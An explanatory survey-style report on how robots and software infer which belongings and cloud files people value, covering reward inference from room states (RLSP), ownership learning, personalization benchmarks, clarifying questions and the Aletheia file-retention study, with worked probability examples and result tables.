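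The Lego car stands out because of the effort it took to build. If a model has over a thousand pieces, somebody probably spent hours on it and would be annoyed to find it in a box of loose bricks. A partly built train set suggests that somebody may want to finish it. But effort is only indirect evidence of attachment, because a person may enjoy building a model and then lose interest in it. People can also be attached to things that took little effort to make. Kwon and colleagues contrast the Lego car with "a toy car built by a toddler", which implies that the toddler's car can go back in the toy box. Many parents would rather lose the Lego car, which they could rebuild from the instructions, than the toddler's car, which is as hard to replace as the child's drawing.

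Condition is better evidence about usefulness. The robot threw away a browning, half-eaten banana, a choice few owners would regret. But wear can be a sign of value as well as damage. A grease-stained recipe card looks worse than a clean one, but it may be the one the family uses every week.

The right action can depend on what an object contains. The robot kept an unopened can of yerba mate on the desk, though an empty can would probably have been trash. But the robot could see objects only from the outside. The researchers say their system cannot open boxes or move clutter, so the boxes of treasured things that Kirk and Sellen found in people's homes would have looked to it like any other boxes.

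A photograph doesn't show whether an object was a gift, who made it or what it reminds the owner of. The system couldn't ask about these things, because the LLM was limited to questions that a picture could answer. More photographs of the same object would not have helped much either. People rated the LLM's questions as less useful and relevant with each round, and the researchers suspect that little is left to ask about something like a keyboard without handling it or talking to people in the room. To judge anything that depends on an object's history, a robot would need a record of that history or an answer from the owner.

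Common sense therefore seems most useful for identifying things that almost nobody would want. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system, Thea, that applies it in this limited way. In one demonstration, Thea waits until nobody is at a desk, then loads a page of rules about what to remove and keep. On the desk it finds a juice bottle, a laptop plugged into a power bank and some other items. It throws away only the bottle, after confirming that it is empty, and leaves everything it is unsure about.

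MessySurfaces has no equivalent of this caution. Leaving an object alone is one of the possible answers, but it scores nothing if most annotators preferred something else, and wrongly throwing an object away is penalized no more than wrongly wiping it. Thea keeps things when it is uncertain, which is more sensible when the alternative is throwing them away. It can also ask permission before it touches something personal, but in the demonstration it messages the owner about the bottle and carries on without waiting for a reply.

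A single demonstration can't show how often Thea would choose correctly. Thea's software protects the owner's belongings less firmly than it prevents collisions. Thea checks its distance from nearby obstacles before it moves, and the software can block a movement whatever the language model decides. The rules about what to keep are only text that the model weighs against everything else. After Thea drops the bottle, a second model checks the camera images to see whether the robot's grippers are empty and no bottle is visible outside the bin. This check would succeed even if the owner had been saving the bottle.

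## The unbroken vase: reading what people care about from how they left things

A robot can sometimes infer part of an object's history from its current state. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door but forgets to forbid the shortest route, which runs over a vase. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now while walking through the room, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have done so. Since the vase is still unbroken, the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

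*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the idea in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes some care, so few people would do it without a reason. Dust gathers on a vase whatever its owner wants, so a dusty vase is not a sign that anyone wants it that way. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) applies the same reasoning to an elaborate house of cards. Somebody must have worked hard to build it, as with a Lego car on a desk.

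People seem to make such inferences easily. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people plans of small rooms, each with a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Participants judged which corner the person who dropped the crumbs was heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used. A computer model that reconstructed the possible paths closely matched their average judgments (correlation 0.94). But the participants knew that the person had walked directly to one corner, whereas people at home wander, change their minds and put things down for no particular reason.

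### From the room back to the reward

Shah and colleagues represent what Alice cares about as a reward function, which gives every state of the room a score:

reward(s) = θ₁ × f₁(s) + θ₂ × f₂(s) + …

Each f is a feature of the state s, such as the number of broken vases, and each θ is the weight Alice gives that feature. If she dislikes broken vases, that weight is negative. The robot doesn't know the weights. It sees a single state, s₀, and calculates how probable that state would be under each possible set of weights:

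p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(τ | θ) over every history τ that ends in s₀

A history is a sequence of states and actions that starts T steps before the robot arrives. To find its probability, the robot multiplies the probability of the starting state by two numbers for each step: the chance that Alice would choose that action if her weights were θ, and the chance that the action would lead to the next state.

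The method assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often. Her probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected total reward. In an invented example, Alice crosses the room once, either over the vase or around it. The detour costs her 2.2 points of effort. A broken vase costs her 5.2 points if she cares about it and nothing if she doesn't:

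p(vase intact | she cares) = e^−2.2 ÷ (e^−2.2 + e^−5.2) ≈ 0.95

p(vase intact | she doesn't care) = e^−2.2 ÷ (e^−2.2 + e^0) ≈ 0.10

Only one history leaves the vase intact here, so the robot needs only that history's probability. In a larger room, many routes would leave it intact, and the robot would add their probabilities.

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), begins with a guess at the weights and predicts how Alice would act if they were right. It then takes into account the pasts that could have ended in s₀, giving more influence to the likelier ones, and adjusts the weights to make the observed state more probable. It repeats these steps until the weights settle. RLSP uses dynamic programming, which reuses the results from each time step in the next, so it doesn't have to go through the histories one by one. It also assumes that each weight is probably close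 to zero, so a weight stays there unless the state of the room is evidence for a different value.

Finally, the robot combines what it has inferred with what Alice asked for:

final weights = inferred weights + λ × weights from the instruction

The researchers choose λ, which sets how much the instruction counts.

### The vase and the file

The two probabilities for the vase can go straight into Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that Alice cares and that she doesn't. Now compare the vase with a file that has been in a folder for a year. Suppose the file would survive with probability 0.99 if its owner valued it, and 0.95 if not, since most people rarely delete anything:

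Vase: (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90

File: (0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

An object's survival is evidence that its owner values it only if neglect would have destroyed it. The vase's survival raises the probability that Alice cares about it from 0.50 to 0.90, because the vase is 9.5 times as likely to survive if she cares as if she doesn't. The file is only about 1.04 times as likely to survive if she cares, so its survival barely changes the probability.

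The longer a file survives, the more likely it is that its owner values it, but this probability rises slowly. If the same chances applied independently each year, it would reach just 0.60 after ten years. Even that is probably too high, because people often forget the files they have stored and can't decide to keep a file they don't remember.

Some files do survive a real risk of deletion. Suppose an owner goes through a folder by hand and deletes nine out of ten of the files they don't want. If each file they value has a 0.95 chance of being kept, then any file left afterwards, like the vase, has a 0.90 chance of being one the owner wants. A program would need to know about the clear-out to draw this conclusion, because the surviving files look no different from files that nobody has checked.

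The same applies to a child's drawing. If it has been on the floor of a busy hallway for a month without a footprint, people have probably been stepping around it. It would have survived in an attic box whether or not anyone cared about it, so this method is least informative about the treasured things that people store in boxes.

### What happened in the grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in grid worlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In most tests, the robot's instruction left out something Alice wanted. They compared RLSP with a robot that only followed the instruction and with two cautious robots. One lost points for any change to the features of the room. The other used relative reachability, which penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach, such as breaking something nobody can mend.

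| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples to pick | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeded | Depended on the penalty | Depended on the penalty | Succeeded |
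| Batteries, partial instruction | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the train test, the robot that avoided all change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since the train would have moved regardless of what Alice wanted. In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice had picked them, and picked more.

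The battery test shows an ambiguity that also matters for possessions. Alice started with two batteries and used one to keep the train running. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she didn't want batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state. This did no harm in the test. But an owner who has burned four of six candles may be saving the last two, and a robot that reasoned like this could take the shrinking supply as a sign that the owner doesn't want candles.

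In the last test, the robot knew where Alice had started, and her route to her goal went nowhere near the vase. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero. The vase was on the robot's route, and the robot broke it. The inference was sound, because there was no evidence of whether Alice cared about the vase, but the robot mistakenly acted as if this meant she didn't. An agent told to free up disk space could delete an old file for the same reason.

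RLSP can't separate the two cases because it produces only one best set of weights, and a weight of zero can mean either. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that estimates the whole range of plausible weights. Where that range is wide, a robot could act cautiously or ask Alice. This version was slower and noisier in early experiments, so they did not test it further.

The robot stopped breaking the far-away vase when the researchers no longer told it where Alice had started. It then had to consider starting points from which her shortest route crossed the vase, so the intact vase counted as evidence again. Elsewhere, not knowing the starting point usually weakened the inferences but left the robot's behavior much the same. In the room with the vase on the robot's route, RLSP had inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets because her likely routes crossed them. This small error disappeared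 when the unknown starting point made the robot consider more routes.

### A choice among states

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, later suggested a more direct interpretation. They treat many kinds of human behavior, including demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off, as choices from a set of options that nobody may have listed. The state of a room fits this pattern if the person has implicitly chosen it from all the states the room could be in:

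p(s₀ | reward) = e^(β × average reward of the histories that end in s₀) ÷ the sum of the same term for every possible state

Here β is higher for people who choose the better option more consistently. In one example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, so the robot should too. The carpets in Alice's room are not meant to be informative, because walking on them leaves no trace.

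The two formulas are close but not equivalent, and the original is better at allowing for a mess that nobody chose. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that lead to a state, so a state that can come about in many ways is likely even if nobody wants it. The later choice formula averages the histories' rewards, so their number makes no difference. Suppose a robot describes a desk only as clear or cluttered. An indifferent owner would leave it cluttered 90% of the time, and an owner who likes clutter would almost always do so. If both kinds of owner are equally likely at the start, seeing a cluttered desk raises the probability that the owner likes clutter to about 0.53 (1 ÷ 1.9) under the original formula. Under the choice formula, an indifferent owner is equally likely to choose either state, so the probability rises to about 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.5).

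Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, this error makes the robot update strongly toward the opposite of what the person wants. For example, if an owner has no permission to delete a folder, an agent that doesn't know this would conclude that the owner chose to keep it.

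### What the method takes for granted

RLSP needs an accurate model of how the environment changes by itself. Without one, as Shah and colleagues point out, the robot can't easily tell whether a person produced what it sees. For example, junk mail piles up on a hall table because the post keeps arriving. If the robot's model leaves out mail deliveries, the only explanation for the pile is that somebody put it there, so the robot will infer that the owner collects junk mail and protect it. The same error could lead a program to conclude that someone wants the temporary files their software creates.

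Inferring what people care about from how they left things also requires a good model of the person. In *Human irrationality* (2021), robots inferred preferences poorly when they treated a short-sighted person as Boltzmann-rational. Such a person may head for a small nearby reward without considering a larger one farther away, and the robot then concludes that the larger one isn't worth much to them. An owner who leaves a box in the hall because sorting it would be tiring today could mislead a robot in the same way.

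How serious such errors are depends on their form. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that a small error in the model of the person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. People can be wrong about the environment, too. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard methods can treat a person's misconceptions as preferences. That work concerns feedback, but the same thing could happen with files. Someone who wrongly believes that deleting a photo from a phone leaves a copy online may delete photos they would hate to lose.

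RLSP's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. When the assumed time was too short, RLSP performed worse, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. When the assumed time was too long, RLSP still inferred correctly what the robot should avoid, but it did worse at the apple task, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests little interest in apples. Overestimating the time didn't lead to a wrong inference about the vase because Alice did care about it. If she had moved in yesterday and the robot assumed she had lived there for years, it would be far too confident that she valued everything still intact.

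Computation has become less of an obstacle. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that infers a person's goal from a single snapshot by tracing possible paths backward from where the person is now. The technique comes from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light back from the camera. The method needs about 10 sampled paths for each possible goal, while an earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues needed over 300,000 in a grid of 49 squares.

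Knowledge of how the world works is harder to supply. Lindner and Shah extended RLSP with neural networks that learn to predict earlier actions and states. From a single state, a simulated running robot called Cheetah learned roughly how to balance on its front leg. But Lindner and Shah thought this approach was unlikely to work for real robots without better learned models. Today's LLMs have much of the everyday knowledge that RLSP's designers had to program by hand, such as how mail piles up, so they could probably infer roughly what people care about from the state of a real home. They would still learn little from finding a file that would have survived without anyone's effort.

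Even with a perfect model, the inferred reward tends to favor leaving things as they are. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias" and argues that the robot usually needs other evidence before changing anything. If Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to clean it, the inferred weights won't favor tidiness, because she left it that way. A single parameter, λ, sets how much the instruction counts in every conflict with the preferences inferred from the room. If it is too low, the robot tidies nothing, and if it is too high, the robot may clear away the drawing along with the leaflets. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer the robot to notice these conflicts and ask Alice what to do, although on a cluttered desk that could mean asking about almost every object.

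## Learning who owns an object and what it means to them

An unbroken vase suggests that somebody in the home cares about it, but doesn't show who. A housemate might happily throw away a chipped mug that its owner has had since childhood, so a robot that takes orders from the housemate needs some idea of whose mug it is. Knowing who owns an object tells the robot whose opinion counts, but not whether anyone would miss the object, since people also own dead batteries and empty packets.

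### Rules about other people's belongings

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns both who owns what and what a robot may do with it. The system stores:

- **Owners:** for each object and person, the probability that the person owns the object. These can add up to more than 1, because people may own things jointly.
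- **Rules:** general prohibitions, such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns". The robot may do anything that no rule forbids.
- **Exceptions:** permissions for single objects. For example, the robot may handle all of Blake's things except a favorite pencil.

Suppose the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows about, and therefore 75% sure that the rule protects the wallet. It leaves the wallet alone if 75% is above a threshold set by the user, and otherwise throws it away. With a threshold of 80%, the robot would throw away a wallet that probably belongs to Alexis. The threshold also doesn't depend on how bad a loss would be, so a wallet gets no more protection than a soda can.

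If nobody has claimed an object, the robot guesses its owner from its position, its color and how recently each person touched it. It can then learn from people's objections. As Tan and colleagues point out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" contains an owner, an order and a reason for the order. A plain "Don't throw that away" contains only the order, so the robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the owner:

P(Alexis owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Alexis owns it) × P(Alexis owns it) ÷ P(forbidden)

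In an invented example, the robot initially gives Alexis a 0.4 chance of owning a notebook and Blake a 0.2 chance, independently of each other. Its only rule about throwing things away protects owned objects. The chance that neither person owns the notebook is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the chance that the rule protects it is 0.52. If either person owns the notebook, the rule certainly protects it. After the reprimand, the probabilities are:

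Alexis: 1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.77

Blake: 1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.38

The result depends on the robot's other rules. If it also has a rule against throwing away red things, and the notebook is red, P(forbidden) is 1 and the probability that Alexis owns the notebook stays at 0.4, because the color already explains the reprimand.

If the robot has only the ownership rule, it will tend to take any objection as a sign that someone owns the object, even if Alexis objected because an unclaimed notebook still has blank pages. Tan and colleagues therefore have the robot look for new rules when more than 10% of the instructions it has received conflict with its existing rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what. Either way, it doesn't learn how much the object matters, because the update is the same for a diary as for a half-used notepad.

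The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks. Three people owned five each, and nobody owned the other five. Each person's blocks lay close together, and their owner had usually touched them most recently. Once the robot knew who owned half of the blocks, it predicted the owners of the rest with 90% accuracy. But a robot that always answered "not this person's" would probably have scored about 75%, because each person owned only a quarter of the blocks.

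In another test, the robot had to throw away every block that the owners' rules allowed, without knowing them in advance. The simulation corrected it after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed it could throw everything away. But a robot that threw nothing away would have made only five, one for each unowned block, and nobody would have lost anything. In a real home, there may be nobody around to stop the robot's early mistakes.

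Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When a user stopped it with "No Baxter, that's mine!", it correctly inferred that the other red objects were also this user's and left them alone. It refused when a second person told it to throw away an object it had inferred was the first user's, but it complied once the second person claimed to be the only owner. Such trust would be risky in a shared home, where housemates can be wrong about who owns what. The system also cannot represent borrowing.

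### Watching who uses what

*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) infers ownership from who handles an object over time, so people don't have to tell the robot what they own. A four-legged robot with a camera moves around an office, recognizes people and objects it has seen before, and logs who did what with which object, where and when. If somebody asks it to find Simba's backpack, a language model searches the log and classifies each backpack as belonging to one person, shared, or of unknown ownership.

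The model's instructions treat drinking from a mug as better evidence than holding it, and holding it as better than standing near it. They also favor evidence that is recent, repeated and consistent. The model makes a new judgment for every request, so its answer can change as the log grows.

The robot also chooses where to gather evidence. It stays in a room while it expects something to happen there, then moves to one that is often busy or that it hasn't visited recently. In simulated offices, it moved between rooms about 30 times per run and missed about 400 changes. A version that moved 105 times missed 107 changes. Staying where it expects activity means the robot moves less, but it also learns less about quiet rooms, where people are likely to store things they rarely use.

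COOL answered all five ownership questions correctly in a test based on an invented day at an office. Without the records of who handled what, it got 33% right. A more convincing test asked 30 ownership questions about three hours of a sitcom, in which characters change clothes and pass objects around. COOL answered 84% of them correctly. Accuracy was still 81% when Huber and colleagues removed 40% of the observations, but it fell to 50% when they mixed up half of the identities. The system can miss many events and still answer most questions correctly, as long as it recognizes the people and objects in the events it observes.

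In a real office with 10 people and 20 objects, the robot went to the right person's object in 37 of 40 trials. The trials were fairly easy in one respect, because the log linked each target to one person.

The person who uses a household object is often not its owner. Whoever washes the dishes, for example, handles everybody's mugs. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that ownership may be uncertain when people borrow objects, move them or handle them only briefly. COOL can then answer "shared" or "unknown", but only if the evidence looks weak or mixed. If a housemate borrows a drill for a month, the log may show twenty uses by the housemate and none by the owner, which looks like strong evidence that the drill belongs to the housemate.

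Handling an object is even weaker evidence of attachment to it. A log of handling would contain nothing about a dead relative's watch that nobody uses. The robot could reasonably answer "unknown", but if it followed Tan and colleagues' rule, it might then throw the watch away, because the rule protects only things that somebody probably owns.

### What an object's history adds

An object may be valuable largely because of events that happened before the robot arrived. Kim, Lhim and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models can use written records of such events. The benchmark covers 69 people and 50 objects. Each object's record includes its owner, how the owner got it and dated events.

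One record describes a toy robot that its owner, Vesper, made from a plastic bottle, a pump dispenser, fabric scraps and cardboard tubes. Vesper glued its head back on after one fall, strengthened its limbs with thread from a grandmother's sewing kit after another, and later dressed it up for a party. A robot that sorted waste by material might put most of this toy in the recycling. A close-up like those that Kwon and colleagues' robot takes could show the stitches, but not that the thread came from a grandmother's sewing kit.

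In the questions about history, the model sees a photograph of an object and has to say when the photograph was taken. For one photograph of a doll, the correct answer is that it was taken after the owner put a blue ribbon in the doll's hair but before the owner posed the doll with a hand on its hip. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model or system | History questions (%) | Whole benchmark (%) |
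|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 88.6 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard version | 43.0 | 56.7 |
| PersonaVLM, built for personalization | 34.2 | 51.3 |
| RAP, built for personalization | 10.1 | 33.4 |

The best models here, from 2025, could already match a photograph to a written history almost every time. Systems built for personalization did much worse, probably in part because they run on smaller or older models.

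Across the benchmark, the most common mistake was reasoning about the wrong person or object. On one type of question, Gemini's accuracy rose from 84% to 97% when Kim and colleagues edited similar-looking people and objects out of the pictures. If a home has two identical mugs and one came from a grandparent, a robot that makes this kind of mistake could protect the wrong mug.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can judge what an object is worth to its owner. One type of counting question comes close, such as how many of the mugs in a picture a man called Jethro would keep in his collection. GPT-5 answered 64% of these questions correctly, and Gemini 60%. But the model is supposed to decide from Jethro's tastes, such as his favorite colors, so it would count a present from his sister as unwanted if he disliked the color. Gemini also wrote most of the histories, so they may be tidier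 than real ones.

### Deciding what to ask

Often only the owner can supply this history. Hu and colleagues designed EgoAsk to ask owners only useful questions.

In EgoAsk, the owner wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When an object comes into view, the system looks up tasks the robot might later do with it, such as fetching a cup or putting it away. For each task, an LLM identifies a personal fact that could affect what the robot should do. The LLM must then give two plausible answers and explain how each would change the robot's action. As in APRICOT, a question isn't worth asking if the answer wouldn't change the action.

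A robot's question about a mug is useful if the answer could change what the robot does with it. "Whose is this?" is useful because the robot would fetch the mug for one person and not another. "Who gave it to you?" isn't useful if the robot only fetches mugs and puts them away. It becomes useful if the robot can also throw out chipped mugs, because the owner might want to keep a chipped mug from a grandmother but not one from a trade fair.

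The test therefore identifies questions about attachment only if the robot's tasks include some where it matters. Hu and colleagues give examples of information their system might need about 15 objects. Most of the examples concern ownership, use, sharing and storage. Throwing something away comes up only for a paper cup, and none of the examples mentions sentimental value.

EgoAsk then drops questions that the owner has already answered. It scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the owner is doing and for usefulness to the robot, then multiplies the two scores. If somebody is drinking from a cup, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" could score 2 × 2 = 4. The system asks the question with the highest score, or waits if they all score 0. Because relevance depends on what the owner is doing, the system won't ask about a box in the attic until somebody opens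 it.

Unlike COOL, which treats handling as evidence of ownership, EgoAsk prompts the LLM not to infer an object's owner from who is holding it. However, its scores don't include how likely each answer is or how much harm a mistake would do.

### The burden on the owner

In Hu and colleagues' study, 18 people tidied a simulated home in three rounds, with five objects in each. In one round they chose what to tell the robot, in another it asked questions afterwards, and in another it asked while they worked. The robot could ask up to three questions per object, or 15 per round, though the researchers do not report how many it actually asked. Participants rated several burdens from 1 to 7:

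| Burden (lower is better) | User chose what to say | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The robot's questions made it easier for participants to know what to tell it, and they had less to remember when it asked during the task. There is weaker evidence that asking during the task also caused more interruptions. Overall workload hardly differed, so the questions seem to have changed the kind of effort more than the amount. Eleven of the 18 participants liked questions during tidying best.

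Some participants said the robot's questions led them to mention facts they wouldn't have volunteered, such as what they used a laptop for. But Hu and colleagues did not measure whether what the robot learned was accurate or complete. The researchers also supplied the objects, as in Fashae and colleagues' study, so the questions could not reveal any real attachment to them.

Asking about everything would be impractical. At three questions per object, a home with 1,000 objects could require 3,000 answers. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the robot would otherwise do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an owner would miss an object, and losing it would then cost them 100 points. Answering a question costs 2 points, and storing something they don't want costs 1. The expected costs are:

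Throw it away: 0.05 × 100 = 5

Ask, then follow the answer: 2

Keep it without asking: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

Asking is better than throwing the object away on a guess, but keeping it is better still. If the object is in the way and storing it would carry a penalty of 10 points, keeping it has an expected penalty of 9.5, and asking becomes the best choice. A robot could therefore save its questions for things that look unwanted and take up valuable space.

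The robot also has to ask the right person. In the notebook example, Alexis probably owns it, but Blake's 0.38 is high enough that the robot should ask both before throwing it away. A log like COOL's could help even when it is wrong about the owner, because the housemate who has had the drill for a month probably knows whose it is.

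## Aletheia: predicting which cloud files their owners would keep

Cloud storage lets researchers study retention value with things people own. The account usually identifies the owner, and with that person's permission a researcher can show them their files and ask about each one. Many of the household studies had to use generic objects that had never belonged to their participants.

### Forgotten files

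In a study published in 2018, 100 people each looked at ten files from their own Dropbox or Google Drive accounts. They had forgotten that half of the files were there, and 83% wanted to delete at least one file. In the lecture *Retrospective Security and Privacy* (2018), Ur and Mondal report that 48% of participants wanted to delete or encrypt at least half of the files they saw. People deleted files mainly because they saw no future use for them, and encrypted files mainly for privacy.

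Poet reports in *Clearing the Cloud* that Chris Kanich, one of the researchers, had expected people to be "digital packrats" who wouldn't want to delete anything. Kanich compares an online account with a shoebox of mementos, which a person could go through in an afternoon. Few people go through thousands of files this way, so their accounts fill up with files they never decided to keep.

Forgetting makes it harder to measure how much people value keeping a file. Someone who has forgotten a photo can't miss it, but might still be sorry to learn it was gone.

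### Why people keep files

*Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage* (Khan, Tran and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that predicts what owners want to do with their files. The researchers named it Aletheia, the Greek word for truth, which literally means "un-forgetfulness". They began by interviewing 17 people, who talked about their cloud storage in general and then explained why ten randomly chosen files from their accounts were or weren't useful.

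Participants valued files that brought back memories, belonged to a current project, were useful for reference, changed often (such as a journal), or were shared with someone else. For example, one person valued photos and videos of relatives who had died, and another valued a recent cover letter to adapt for the next job application.

Participants expected sentimental files to stay useful more or less forever, but expected many project files to be useful only for a while. When interviewers asked which files they would try to recover after an accidental deletion, 13 of the 17 mentioned work or school. That question is close to asking about retention value, but people may have thought first of what they needed that week. A student would immediately miss an essay due on Friday, but might not look for a particular family video for years.

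The interviews also covered what makes a file sensitive. Participants' examples included tax documents, passwords, intimate pictures and unflattering photos. Keeping a sensitive file takes up space and also carries a risk, because someone who breaks into the account could misuse an old tax return, for example.

### Asking 108 owners

Khan and colleagues then recruited 108 people online, who let the researchers' software scan their accounts. In the first round, 75 people answered questions about 25 files each, and in the second, 33 answered questions about 50 each, for a total of 3,525 files. For every file, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I consider this file worth keeping". They also rated whether it would be risky or harmful if somebody opened the file without their consent, and chose whether to keep the file as it was, delete it, or protect it with an extra security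 step.

The researchers call the first rating usefulness, but its wording is closer to asking whether a file is worth keeping, which can be true for purely sentimental reasons. They classed a file as not useful only if its owner disagreed with the statement, so a neutral answer counted as useful. With the ratings reduced to two groups, a video of a child's first steps counted the same as a manual barely worth keeping.

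| Owner's view of the file | Share of files | Most common decision |
|---|---|---|
| Worth keeping, not sensitive | 52% | Keep as is (93%) |
| Worth keeping, sensitive | 10% | Protect (58%) |
| Not worth keeping, sensitive | 4% | Delete (90%) |
| Not worth keeping, not sensitive | 34% | Delete (94%) |

The two ratings almost settle what the owner will decide. A program that knew both, and always chose the most common decision for that kind of file, would be right about 90% of the time:

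0.52 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.58 + 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.94 ≈ 0.90

This is less impressive than it looks, because asking whether a file is worth keeping is nearly the same as asking whether to keep it. Owners also wanted to keep or protect about 6% of the files they had just rated as not worth keeping, so even a program that predicted every rating correctly would delete some files against the owner's wishes if it relied on the ratings alone.

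### Predicting the decision in two stages

Aletheia has to work from information that software can collect automatically, without the owner's ratings. This includes a file's size and type, who last modified it and when, whether the owner shares it, and how much space the account uses. For documents, the software also records keywords, topics and the average word embedding. For images, a Google service lists the objects it detects and flags adult, medical or violent content. Another Google service counts personal details such as names, passport numbers and credit card numbers.

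The researchers do not list the date the owner last opened a file. Without it, a photo that somebody looks at every week but never edits can seem as neglected as one they have forgotten.

Khan and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Aletheia first predicts whether the owner would consider a file sensitive and whether they would consider it not worth keeping. It then adds these two predictions to the other information and predicts whether the owner would keep, delete or protect the file.

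| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "keep" | 53% |
| File and account information | 69% |
| The same, plus predicted ratings | 79% |
| The same, plus the owner's actual ratings | 90% |

Adding the predicted ratings cut the error rate from 31% to 21%, even though Aletheia calculated them from much the same information about each file. The prediction of whether a file was worth keeping had an importance of 0.40 in the final classifier, compared with 0.11 for the prediction of its sensitivity. The predicted ratings may help because producing them lets Aletheia learn from the owners' own ratings as well as their decisions. An intermediate step also helped TidyBot, whose LLM chose better places for objects after it had written down a rule.

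The last row of the table matches the 90% from the calculation above. So once a program has an owner's ratings, the file's size, age and contents appear to add almost nothing to its predictions. The remaining errors come from people who made a less common choice, such as the owners who left 39% of their useful, sensitive files unprotected. Some of these owners were satisfied with the account's existing security.

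The 79% may be too high for an owner whose decisions were not in Aletheia's training data. Khan and colleagues tested it on files they had held back from training, but they don't mention holding back whole accounts. Two of the most important features were the account's total size and the space in use, which are the same for every file in an account. If the training data included other files from the same account, Aletheia could have used these figures to identify an owner who deletes a lot. The 79% would then be a fair estimate for someone who has already made a few dozen decisions, but not for a new user.

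### Old documents and old photos

A simpler program could suggest deleting the files that have gone unmodified the longest. To test this, Khan and colleagues gave each file a staleness score from 0 for the newest to 1 for the oldest. In another version, they multiplied staleness by the share of files of the same type that owners had rated as not worth keeping. For example, if owners didn't want to keep 30% of PDFs and 50% of spreadsheets, a PDF with a staleness of 0.9 would score 0.27 and a spreadsheet with a staleness of 0.6 would score 0.30. The program would suggest deleting the spreadsheet first, even though it is newer.

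The researchers compared these rules with Aletheia's first stage using the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, they ranked files from most to least likely to be not worth keeping, moved a cutoff down the list, and calculated precision and recall at each point. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, while a random ranking has an area about equal to the share of files that aren't worth keeping.

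| Method | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule based on age | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Aletheia | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The best rule for documents combined age with file type and did fairly well. The best rule for images used only age and scored about the same as a random ranking would have, since owners considered about a third of their media files not worth keeping.

The interviews suggest that this is because a report matters less once the project is over, while a picture of somebody's children keeps its value and may even gain some. A program that deleted old files would therefore be wrong most often about files people tend to keep for sentimental reasons.

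Aletheia ranked images much better than age did, but apparently not by detecting sentiment. Its most important features for images included file size, words related to finance or medicine, who could edit the file and who had last modified it. File size may help separate photos people took from small pictures they saved from the web. Some participants rated pictures of children and loved ones as sensitive because of their sentimental value, and Khan and colleagues say it "is not feasible" to predict this from the features they used.

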